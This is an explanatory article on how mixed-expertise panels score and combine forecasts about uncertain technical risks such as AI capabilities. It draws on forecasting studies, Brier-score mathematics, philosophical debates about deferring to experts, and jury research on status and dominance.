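# How mixed-expertise panels aggregate judgments about uncertain technical risks

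## What mixed panels estimate and how an estimate is scored

A mixed-expertise panel is a group whose members know different amounts about a technology but must give a joint answer about it. Regulators, companies and scientific bodies use these panels when a technical harm is possible but there are too few past cases to calculate its probability. Members include engineers, economists, doctors, lawyers and sometimes members of the public. Researchers who study these panels mostly want to know whose judgment influences the joint answer and whether that answer is any good.

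Consider a panel of six: two engineers who build AI systems, an economist, an epidemiologist, a lawyer and a lay member. They must say how likely it is that a particular AI system will pass a stated test within a year. The test is to coach novices through a set laboratory procedure, and the organisers have fixed the pass mark in advance. Before anyone speaks, each member writes down a probability. The engineers write 60% and 50%, the economist 30%, the epidemiologist 20%, the lawyer 10% and the lay member 20%. (The panel and its numbers are invented.)

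The engineers average 55% and the other four panelists average 20%. The engineers may know something the others don't, or they may overrate the kind of thing they build. The six may also have answered different questions.

### Four questions that panels run together

The lawyer's 10% might really be an estimate of whether a regulator would allow the system's release, or of whether anyone would come to harm. Discussions like this one tend to merge four questions, and different knowledge bears on each:

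- **Capability now.** What can the system do today? Technical members, meaning people who build or evaluate AI systems, know how to run the tests and read the results. A laboratory scientist may know better whether the test resembles real work.
- **Capability by a date.** What will the system be able to do in a year, or in five? This takes knowledge of how fast such systems have improved, plus some general skill at forecasting.
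- **Risk.** If the system has the ability, how likely is a given harm? The answer depends on who would misuse it, what defences exist and how institutions respond, which an epidemiologist or an economist may understand better than an engineer.
- **Acceptability.** How much risk is too much? This is a matter of values and legal authority, and technical training gives nobody a larger say in it.

Real panels, like the fictional one, get questions about capability by a date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) predicted progress on a benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

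Even the two capability questions are easy to confuse. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. One ability in the survey was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Both groups expected models to gain the listed abilities in 2030 at the earliest, according to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a post announcing the study. But further testing described in the post indicated that models already had some of these abilities, so on those items the respondents needed a test result more than a forecast.

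The same study shows why risk needs its own estimate. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models reached the listed abilities. With the same abilities but added safeguards, such as compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimates fell back close to their starting level.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how 153 novices would do at virus-related laboratory tasks over eight weeks, with or without help from the language models of summer 2025. The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with AI help to complete all three core tasks, about five times the actual 5.2%. Among those with only the internet, 6.6% completed them, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But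 after 65 of the respondents learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their estimates.

It is not always obvious in advance whose knowledge fits a question. The 17 virologists knew the bench work best but were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI-assisted group, compared with 16% for the superforecasters. The groups were small and the differences noisy, so this result supports little more than caution about relying on job titles.

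Economists' forecasts show a similar gap between capability and consequences. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) argue that public debate treats capability, economic effects and policy as one question, and they asked about each separately. About 84% of the variance in economists' forecasts of US growth in 2030 came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what growth would be at a given level of AI progress accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about the pace of AI progress for just 0.3%. The 0.3% figure is probably somewhat too low, because the scenarios were broad and two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different systems. Still, most of the disagreement would have remained if engineers had settled the capability question for these economists.

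The economists' growth forecasts differed only modestly from the general public's, but 13.7% of the economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. Better forecasts would probably not close a gap like this.

Panels often judge what risk is acceptable without discussing it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit for the most advanced AI systems. A capability threshold is an ability beyond which a system counts as too dangerous. A risk threshold states the tolerable risk directly, for instance that the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Anyone who sets a capability threshold has already judged both the risk and its acceptability, whether or not they wrote that judgment down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk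 Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds and that each company applies them in its own way. In US aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* describes government agencies doing the equivalent for nuclear energy, food and medicines.

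The classic statement of this division is the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 study of how US agencies regulate toxic chemicals. It separates risk assessment, which uses facts to describe a danger, from risk management, which weighs what to do about it. The committee thought the two overlap, because assessors must choose between possible inferences where evidence is lacking, and some of those choices are matters of policy. An engineer who slightly raises an estimate "to be on the safe side" has made such a choice, but other panel members will read the result as a fact about the machine.

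### Calibration and informativeness

Once a panel has agreed on its question, its probability estimates should have two separate qualities, calibration and informativeness. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens, so about 30% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 30% probability should occur. Informativeness is how decisive the estimate is.

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same twenty events, ten of which happen. Forecaster A says 50% every time. A is perfectly calibrated, because half the events happen, but A's forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others. Forecaster B says 90% for ten events, nine of which happen, and 10% for the other ten, one of which happens. B is also perfectly calibrated, and B's forecasts are far more useful. Forecaster C sorts the events as B does but says 100% and 0%. C is the most decisive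 of the three but is overconfident, because one of the ten events C calls certain doesn't happen.

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that informativeness can be measured before any outcome is known, for example by how far a forecaster's probabilities lie from 50%. A forecaster can therefore easily fake it by giving more extreme probabilities, so it is valuable only together with calibration. Ranges often have the opposite problem of being accurate but uninformative. An expert who puts the damage from a cyberattack somewhere between nothing and a trillion dollars will almost certainly be right, but will be of little help to anyone drawing up a budget.

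### The Brier score

The usual way to grade a probability comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", that is, by announcing something other than what they believed. For a single yes-or-no event, the modern form is

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the AI system passes its test, the engineer who said 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the lawyer who said 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If the system fails, the engineer scores 0.36 and the lawyer 0.01. Anyone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

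Under this rule, members get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A member who believes the probability is q but announces p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. If the lawyer believes 10%, announcing 10% gives an expected score of 0.09, while rounding down to zero gives 0.10. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

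Averaged over many events, the Brier score splits into three parts, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out:

average score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate term

Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated events that were likely from events that were not. The base-rate term depends only on how often the events happened, and no forecaster can change it. For the three forecasters above:

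| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B (90% or 10%) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C (100% or 0%) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Similarly, in Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and a real set of forecasts scored 0.19, while a flat 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double those on the modern scale.) Because of the base-rate term, two people's scores can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions.

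### What one event cannot show, and why rare harms are worse

Suppose the year ends and the system passes. The engineer has the better score, but the lawyer may still be well calibrated, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, and a short series gives little evidence of it. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 60% chance each, there is about a 90% chance that between four and eight of them will happen. Brier needed 85 rain forecasts to suggest that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Hanea and colleagues note that testing people on event probabilities takes many more questions than testing them on quantities, so organisers often skip the test.

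The difficulty becomes severe with rare harms. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) examined it for earthquakes in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. When the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says "never" has a better expected Brier score than one who says 3 in 1,000, because zero is closer to the truth. For a safety panel, this ranking is backwards. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, avoids this because a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

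No choice of score can make up for missing data. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000 across 10,000 map cells. The first implies about ten cells with an earthquake and the second about three. Their method could favour the higher forecast only if more than twelve cells had an earthquake, and the lower only if fewer than two did, so either of the expected results would have been inconclusive. Panels on AI have far fewer than 10,000 comparable cases. For example, the biorisk survey's two epidemic estimates, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, imply a 97% and an 86% chance of a decade without such an epidemic, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

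Judging forecasts only on the extreme events that occurred gives the best score to whoever always predicts catastrophe. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that under this practice even the most skilful forecasters look bad, and a proper score is no longer proper.

Scoring people on questions that resolve soon partly solves this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and the six-member panel's question would qualify. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether skill on such questions carries over to judging a rare harm.

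### Two stages at which a panel can go wrong

So far each member has answered alone. A panel has to turn six judgments into one, and it can fail while the members are forming their judgments or when it combines them.

Suppose the chair, instead of collecting the estimates in private, lets the first engineer open the meeting with a confident 60%. The second engineer stays at 50%, but the economist now says 50%, the lay member 45%, the epidemiologist 40% and the lawyer 30%. The average has risen from 32% to 46%. If the engineer described a trial run that the others had not heard about, they learned something, and the new average may well be better. If they moved because an engineer said it, they showed deference, which means adopting a judgment because of who holds it rather than the reasons given. If the engineer's confidence or speaking time moved them further than the engineer's accuracy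 warrants, that is dominance. The minutes would look much the same in all three cases. The estimates now range from 30% to 60% instead of 10% to 60%, and an outsider could easily mistake the narrower spread for independent agreement.

The combining rule can distort the result just as much, even when the private estimates stay the same. Their average is 32% and their median is 25%. Counting each engineer twice gives 37.5%, and using only the engineers' estimates gives 55%. A minister could reasonably act differently on 25% than on 55%, and the choice between them depends on a view about whose knowledge fits the question, even when it looks like a technical detail.

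Hanea and colleagues distinguish mathematical aggregation, in which a formula combines separate estimates, from behavioural aggregation, in which members talk until they agree on a single judgment. Bodies that must negotiate a joint text, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, lean towards the behavioural kind. Their members influence one another and settle their differences in the same conversation, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of the two caused a poor answer. A formula keeps these stages separate, but it can only combine the numbers it receives. If four of the six members repeat the first speaker's estimate, no set of weights will recover what those four believed before the discussion.

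## When a non-specialist should defer to a specialist

When the first engineer on the example panel said 60%, four other members raised their estimates. Whether they were right to depends partly on their reasons. Deference, or adopting a judgment because of who holds it, is often sensible. Most patients defer to a radiologist about what a scan shows, and they would do worse by reading it themselves. Deference is less clearly sensible on a mixed-expertise panel, because the organisers wanted several judgments and a member who defers repeats one they already have.

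### Deference and what resembles it

Observers can easily confuse deference with weighing advice, being persuaded, conforming or keeping quiet. Small changes to the scene separate them.

Suppose the lay member estimates a risk at 20% and then hears the engineer's estimate of 60%. If she sets her own reasons aside and writes 60%, she is deferring. If she writes 35%, she has given the advice some weight. She later reads about a failed trial that the engineer hasn't seen. If she was weighing the advice, she lowers her estimate, but if she was deferring, she keeps it at 60% until the engineer's estimate changes. The distinction is not sharp, since a member can give advice so much weight that little else affects her estimate.

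Suppose the engineer describes a trial in which most novices followed the system's instructions correctly, and the epidemiologist raises her estimate from 20% to 40%. If she would have raised it just as far had the lawyer read out the same trial report, the reasons persuaded her. A second check uses a condition that Baril calls content-independence in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of a book of the same name. Under this condition, a person who accepts a claim on authority would have had the same reason to accept a different claim from that authority. If the epidemiologist would have lowered her estimate to 5% had the engineer said 5% without explanation, she is deferring.

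Conformity means matching a group in order to fit in. When the engineer leads the majority, conformity and deference usually move a member's estimate in the same direction. They are easier to distinguish when the engineer estimates the risk at 60% and four other members estimate it at 20%, because a newcomer who defers moves to 60% and one who conforms moves to 20%. Silence differs from both because the silent member's estimate doesn't change. Suppose the lawyer says nothing after the engineer speaks, and the chair records agreement. If the lawyer would still write 10% on a private slip, the panel has lost that estimate even though nobody deferred.

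### The argument for deferring

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has made the best-known case for deference. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she argues that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons on the matter rather than adding to them, which philosophers call preemption. Preemption is justified when the person conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working the question out alone. The person still has the old reasons but no longer counts them, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

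The main argument for this view is about track records, and Zagzebski takes it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the lawyer gets a certain kind of question wrong more often than the engineer does. The lawyer could think each question through and then give the engineer's answer some extra weight. But in some cases the lawyer would still choose their own answer, and in those cases the lawyer's higher error rate would remain. The lawyer can match the engineer's accuracy only by following the engineer every time.

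Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people do worse than rats. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subject must predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of the trials, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

To show that the rest of a panel should adopt an engineer's estimate, the argument needs four premises:

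1. Engineers have more of the relevant evidence than the other members, and use it better.
2. That evidence bears on the question the panel must answer.
3. A non-specialist can tell which engineer is reliable.
4. Deferring loses nothing that the panel needs.

### More evidence, but not all of it

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. People who build and test AI systems clearly meet this standard for questions about what those systems do. But they have only more of the evidence than everyone else, and preemption, in which a non-specialist replaces their own judgment with the specialist's, requires the specialist to have nearly all of it.

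Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption with the example of Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience is evidence against this, but Einstein had surely considered everyday experience. If she weighs it against his judgment, she counts it twice and moves away from the better answer. A lawyer on a panel makes the same mistake by taking ten points off the engineer's estimate because "companies exaggerate" if the engineer already allowed for exaggeration.

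Grundmann's argument holds only under three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that:

- she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks,
- the expert's judgment rests on matters outside the expert's field, or
- the same evidence allows several equally rational answers.

Grundmann thinks exceptions to deference are unusual when a layperson consults an expert, but they are closer to the norm on a mixed panel. The organisers may have invited the epidemiologist because she has watched novices fail at laboratory procedures, something the engineers haven't done. The two engineers have similar training but gave 60% and 50%, which suggests that the evidence doesn't determine a single number.

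The track-record argument is also weaker for estimates than for yes-or-no answers. Suppose the engineer and the epidemiologist each estimate what share of novices will complete the procedure. The engineer is typically off by 10 percentage points and the epidemiologist by 15, and their errors are unrelated. The plain average of their estimates is typically off by only about 9 points, so it is more accurate than the engineer's estimate alone. If the epidemiologist were typically off by 20 points, the average would be off by about 11, and the panel would do better to use the engineer's estimate or give the epidemiologist's a smaller weight.

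*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption is especially problematic when the layperson and the authority already lean the same way. For example, if the epidemiologist is 70% confident of a pass and the engineer, on separate evidence, is 60% confident, replacing her reasons with the engineer's judgment lowers her confidence to 60%. But both sets of evidence favour a pass, so together they may justify more than 70%.

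Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects preemption and argues that experts should serve as advisors, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else a person knows. She points out that, even for someone who cares only about being right, always following the authority is a worse policy than following it except when one knows it is wrong. The better policy works only for people who keep considering their own evidence.

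Much of the dispute is about what to do when an expert says something absurd. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the prescription seems absurd only because of other things the patient knows, so the patient is weighing evidence after all. Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, but thinks a layperson may still use evidence from outside the expert's field, such as how many other experts disagree.

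For a lay member who knows nothing about AI, the two camps recommend almost the same thing, since Lackey accepts that an expert's word can outweigh nearly everything else when a person knows far too little to judge the question. They disagree about members like the epidemiologist, who know something the engineer doesn't. Lackey has the stronger case here because Grundmann's own conditions for preemption aren't met. But always adding one's own reasons would be no better a rule than always preempting them, since it would repeat Sara's mistake. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) rejects both rules.

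### Whether the evidence answers the question

Expertise covers less than job titles suggest. Grundmann notes that an astrophysicist can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson can, but is no better at seeing that the comet has appeared. He concludes that a field of expertise depends on its methods as well as the objects it studies. An AI engineer's methods therefore give non-specialists strong reason to defer on what the system can do today, but weaker reason to defer on whether novices using it will pass a test in a year's time or whether anyone would misuse it. The virologists who overestimated how many novices would finish their laboratory tasks had a similar problem, since they could not judge from their own knowledge of the work how beginners with a chatbot would fare.

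Panel members who reasonably accepted an engineer's view of a test result can easily keep deferring to that engineer an hour later, without noticing that the discussion has moved to the chance of an epidemic.

Even within the right field, a specialist may have no evidence of their own. Lackey gives the example of Matilda, an experienced oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She was away when the scans arrived and knows the diagnosis only from a brief conversation with a competent colleague. The diagnosis is correct, but Matilda can't answer questions about it. Lackey argues that this makes her a poor source of expert testimony, because people who rely on an expert need to be able to question the judgment. An engineer who works on speech recognition and repeats a colleague's estimate about laboratory coaching is in the same position. Other panel members can check for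 this by asking how the engineer arrived at the estimate and what test result would change it.

### Choosing between engineers

The two engineers on the example panel are only ten points apart. If the second had said 5% instead, the lay member would want to defer but wouldn't know which engineer to defer to. Goldman calls this the problem of the novice and two experts. Unlike a scientist judging another scientist, a novice can't check the experts' claims against their own knowledge of the field.

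Lackey thinks disagreement between engineers is especially awkward for preemption. If each engineer's word replaces all the lay member's other reasons, she has no basis left for comparing them, and she can't accept both. Zagzebski allows that it is important to distinguish degrees of authority when authorities compete, but the lay member still needs some evidence about the engineers to assign those degrees.

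Goldman lists five places where a novice might find it:

- the arguments the experts give,
- the agreement of other experts,
- appraisals by third parties, including credentials,
- the experts' interests and biases, and
- their past record.

A novice often can't tell whether the premises of a specialist's argument are true or whether they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that the novice can still learn something from how specialists respond to each other. If one engineer answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. But he warns that quick and polished replies are a poor sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. A panel that judges engineers by how they perform in discussion may therefore reward confidence.

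A specialist's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. An engineer whose employer sells AI systems has a comparable stake, which the other panel members can take into account. A bias shared by everyone in a field is much harder to spot, because any specialist a novice consults for a second opinion has it too.

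Goldman thinks experts' past records may be a novice's best source of evidence about whom to trust. Today only a specialist can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether the specialist was right. Forecasts about AI can be checked in the same way, usually much sooner. But few panel members arrive with a record of scored forecasts, and Goldman admits that a juror can't look up an expert witness's record. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices' attempts to choose between experts will reliably leave them with a better-justified view.

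Lackey suggests that people can recognise a good advisor more easily than a reliable authority. They can tell who explains clearly, listens and takes objections seriously. These qualities help a panel learn what an engineer knows, but an engineer who is clear and patient can still misjudge the risk.

### Reputation and accuracy in six workshops

In practice, people often rely on reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested how well reputation predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, ecology, and animal and plant health. Each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, from senior specialists to relative novices with some training.

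Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated themselves and the others from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions about the workshop's topic. Each person's status was the average rating they received from colleagues. Participants then answered five to ten factual questions, saw the group's answers, discussed the differences and answered again in private. The researchers knew the true answers and measured how far each person's best guesses were from them.

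Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Their self-ratings correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had heard each person's background described for about a minute. People with more years of experience also tended to get higher ratings.

The ratings predicted accuracy much less well. Across the six workshops, the correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 afterward. A negative correlation means that higher-status participants made smaller errors. None was statistically significant.

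Reputation may still have some value. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant, so workshops of this size could easily miss a modest relationship. After discussion, five of the six correlations were negative. The average of all six, weighted toward the larger groups, was about −0.2 in both rounds. This suggests that status carried a little information, but it would account for less than 4% of the differences in accuracy, far less than the participants seem to have expected.

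In every workshop except the fifth, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the best-regarded member's answers, or more accurate. In the fifth, that person was the second most accurate participant and slightly beat the average. The comparison somewhat favours the groups, because it compares their answers after discussion with the best-regarded person's answers before it. Average accuracy improved after discussion in every workshop, so part of the groups' advantage may have come from discussion rather than averaging.

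All the participants were professionals answering life-science questions with known answers, so the study bears on the narrower problem of which specialist to follow. It is not evidence that lay people know as much as engineers, and Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally beat lay people on facts in their own field. They conclude that a panel can identify its accurate members only by testing them. Reputation might be a better guide in a field with quick and clear feedback, such as weather forecasting, but engineers who make long-range predictions about AI seldom get it.

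### What the panel loses

Suppose, though, that the lay member has picked a good engineer. Deferring might still harm the panel, and so might moving only part of the way. In this version of the example, the four members who are not engineers each move halfway towards the first engineer's 60%:

| Member | Private estimate | After moving halfway |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 60% | 60% |
| Second engineer | 50% | 50% |
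| Economist | 30% | 45% |
| Epidemiologist | 20% | 40% |
| Lawyer | 10% | 35% |
| Lay member | 20% | 40% |
| **Mean** | **about 32%** | **45%** |

The mean rises by 13 points although nobody has learned anything new about the system. Each member still has one sixth of the final average, but half of what the four others now report is the first engineer's opinion. The first engineer's effective weight is therefore

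1/6 + 4 × (1/2 × 1/6) = 1/2

The second engineer's estimate has one sixth of the weight in the final mean, and the other four panelists' estimates have one twelfth each. If the first engineer had announced 40% instead of 60%, the final mean would have been 35% instead of 45%, because the panel counted that engineer's view once directly and again through the four estimates it influenced.

Sometimes the first engineer deserves half the weight. If members' errors are unrelated and lean neither high nor low, and the other members are equally accurate, this weighting improves the panel's average only when the first engineer's typical error is less than about three-fifths of everyone else's. An engineer may well be that much better at judging what the system can do now, but may not be at judging how novices will do next year. A chair who thinks the engineer is that much better can assign half the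 weight openly and defend the choice. If members instead make the adjustment in their heads, nobody chooses the weight or can see what it is.

Goldman gives a more general account of why copied opinions add nothing. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. What matters is the ratio

P(follower agrees, if the claim is true) ÷ P(follower agrees, if the claim is false)

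where both probabilities assume that the guru has already made the claim. If the ratio is 1, the follower's agreement is worth nothing, however accurate the guru is.

Suppose a system has an even chance of passing its test, and an engineer predicts a pass for 80% of the systems that go on to pass and 40% of those that go on to fail. If the engineer predicts a pass, the odds of one rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. If four more people with the same record independently predict a pass, the odds rise to 32 to 1, or 97%. But if those four go along with the engineer 90% of the time, whether the engineer is right or wrong, the probability stays at 67%. A chair who mistakes their agreement for independent judgment will put it at 97%.

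Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could count, for example, if the follower is good at choosing whom to follow. If the economist has watched both engineers make forecasts for years, she is more likely to side with one of them when that engineer is right, so the ratio is above 1 and her agreement is evidence. On the example panel, the four members know little about the engineers beyond their job titles, so their agreement adds almost nothing.

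Deference also affects what members say. Lackey argues that people who rely wholly on an authority stop looking for evidence of their own, and have little of it if they later lose faith in the authority. On a panel, deference can also keep evidence from the engineers. If the epidemiologist defers, she may never mention that novices tend to contaminate their samples at a step the engineers have treated as routine. The engineers would probably have lowered their own estimates if they had known this.

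Lackey observes that jurors would be mostly unnecessary if expert witnesses had authority over them. Similarly, if the four other panel members always defer to the engineers, the organisers could have invited only the engineers.

Zagzebski and Lackey mainly ask what one person should believe. A panel member must also decide what to report, which can differ from what they should believe. A lawyer who had to act alone on the question might sensibly believe the engineer's estimate of 60%. But the panel already has that estimate, so it gains more from one based on whatever the lawyer knows independently.

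If the lawyer knows nothing relevant, abstaining is better than copying an engineer's estimate. If all four non-engineers abstain, the panel's answer is 55% and visibly rests on two engineers. If all four copy the first engineer, the answer is 58% and appears to rest on six people. Deference does the least damage on a narrow question of fact, such as how the system scored on last month's test, when the engineer has read the results and nobody else on the panel has anything to add.

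## Who dominates juries and mixed courts

Much of the evidence on dominance, meaning influence beyond what a person's accuracy warrants, comes from courts, where strangers of unequal standing have long had to reach joint decisions. Juries usually consist only of lay people. In mixed courts, lay people and professional judges decide cases together, much as lay members and engineers assess risks together on a technical panel.

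### What researchers can measure

Studies of courts mostly measure how much each person speaks, whom the group chooses as its leader, and how often one person or a small faction persuades the others. If the members of a twelve-person jury spoke equally, each would do about 8% of the talking. Real juries are less equal than that, but this doesn't prove dominance, because a juror who understands the evidence best ought to have more influence. To show that someone had too much influence, a researcher has to know who was right, but many trials have no single correct verdict, as Hans notes in *Juries Judging Science* (2025).

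The presiding judge's opinion is the nearest substitute for a known correct verdict. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided the cases that their juries decided. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil trials. They disagreed about as often in simple cases as in complex ones, which suggests that the main cause was not that jurors misunderstood the evidence. Judges also make mistakes, so their opinions are only a rough check. Jury research can show who influenced a verdict much better than it can show whether anyone had too much influence.

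### Status characteristics theory

Status characteristics theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed from the 1960s on, explains how strangers come to have unequal influence. People who share a task want to know who will be good at it, and without a record of past performance, they guess from visible markers. Some markers bear directly on the task, as a law degree does in court. Others, such as occupation, education, sex or race, may have little to do with it, but people tend to treat them as informative unless something shows otherwise. Members expected to do better then get more chances to speak and a more favorable hearing, and the others defer to them more often. Their success seems to confirm the original guess.

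In this account, dominating a panel doesn't require seeking power, so even a modest, polite engineer could dominate one. The theory also helps explain why members may keep deferring to an engineer after the discussion moves from test results to the chance of harm.

A rival explanation is that people in professional jobs have more practice at meetings and defending a position aloud. *Representation through Participation* (2011), a study of American criminal juries, raises both possibilities. It cites research suggesting that jurors can infer one another's social class from dress, speech and passing remarks. The two explanations imply different remedies. Leaving job titles off the name cards might reduce the effect of expectations, but it would not help a lay member who has never had to argue with a committee.

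### Who speaks on juries

Researchers have rarely been able to watch real juries. The Chicago Jury Project taped several federal deliberations in the 1950s, but the intense protest that followed, which Devine describes in *Jury Decision Making*, pushed the project towards mock trials and interviews. As part of the project, Strodtbeck, James and Hawkins (1957) studied people drawn from the jury rolls as they deliberated on realistic cases. The most active jurors tended to be upper-class men in high-status occupations. Men and people with high-status jobs were also more likely to become foreperson. In the mock juries of Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983), men again participated more than women, and jurors with more education, income and occupational status participated more than those with less.

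York and Cornwell (2006) surveyed people who had served on real juries. Jurors who said they had participated more were more likely to be seen by the others as influential, whatever their sex, race or class. Forepersons were also seen as influential. This suggests that higher-status jurors can gain influence by speaking more, although jurors may simply remember the talkative ones.

The largest of these studies, *Representation through Participation*, used questionnaires from 2,189 jurors on 302 criminal juries in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., in 2000 and 2001. Jurors rated their own participation from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"). Those without a college degree rated theirs about a quarter of a point lower than those with postgraduate education. The gap between jurors with the highest and lowest incomes was slightly smaller and statistically weaker. Both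 differences are modest, given that ratings within a jury had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

Other results fit the theory badly. Black jurors reported participating about 0.4 points more than white jurors of similar age and education, although earlier research on small groups had led the researchers to expect the opposite. Women reported less participation than men only in Los Angeles, mainly because of a gap between Asian American women and men. All of these figures are self-reported, and groups may differ in how willing they are to describe themselves as outspoken.

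Speaking time is an imperfect measure of dominance. A lone dissenter has to make every argument personally and may still lose to a majority whose members can each say little. In the same data, white jurors who began deliberations alone in their opinion had a predicted participation score of 5.8, compared with 5.2 for those who began in agreement with all eleven others.

The best view of real deliberations comes from the Arizona Jury Project, in which Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues filmed fifty civil juries (*Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*). Men spoke more than women on these juries too, but Diamond's findings on influence are more encouraging than the Chicago ones. According to Hans, Diamond found that jurors who seemed to understand the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

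That would be legitimate influence rather than dominance, provided the researchers could distinguish understanding from fluency. They inferred each juror's understanding from what the juror said, so a juror who spoke well may have looked better informed than an equally well-informed juror who spoke little. Hans and others avoided this problem in a mock-jury experiment by testing jurors' knowledge of DNA evidence before and after they deliberated. Jurors with less formal education started with a poorer understanding and gained the most from the discussion. If the better-educated jurors did more of the talking, at least some of what they said seems to have been useful.

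### Credentials and technical evidence

Jurors also have to decide how much to believe expert witnesses, and an experiment can study this while holding the content of the evidence constant. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of a trial in which a worker claimed that PCBs, which are industrial chemicals, had caused his cancer. The worker's expert testified in either technical or plain language, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. The expert also had either prestigious degrees and 45 published papers on cancer, or degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer papers.

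Each juror then privately estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness. The average estimates were:

| Expert's testimony | Impressive credentials | Modest credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language | 96% | 49% |
| Plain language | 53% | 70% |

Better credentials raised the average by 47 percentage points when the testimony was technical. When it was plain, the expert with modest credentials did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues suggest that jurors who cannot follow an argument rely on cues about the person making it.

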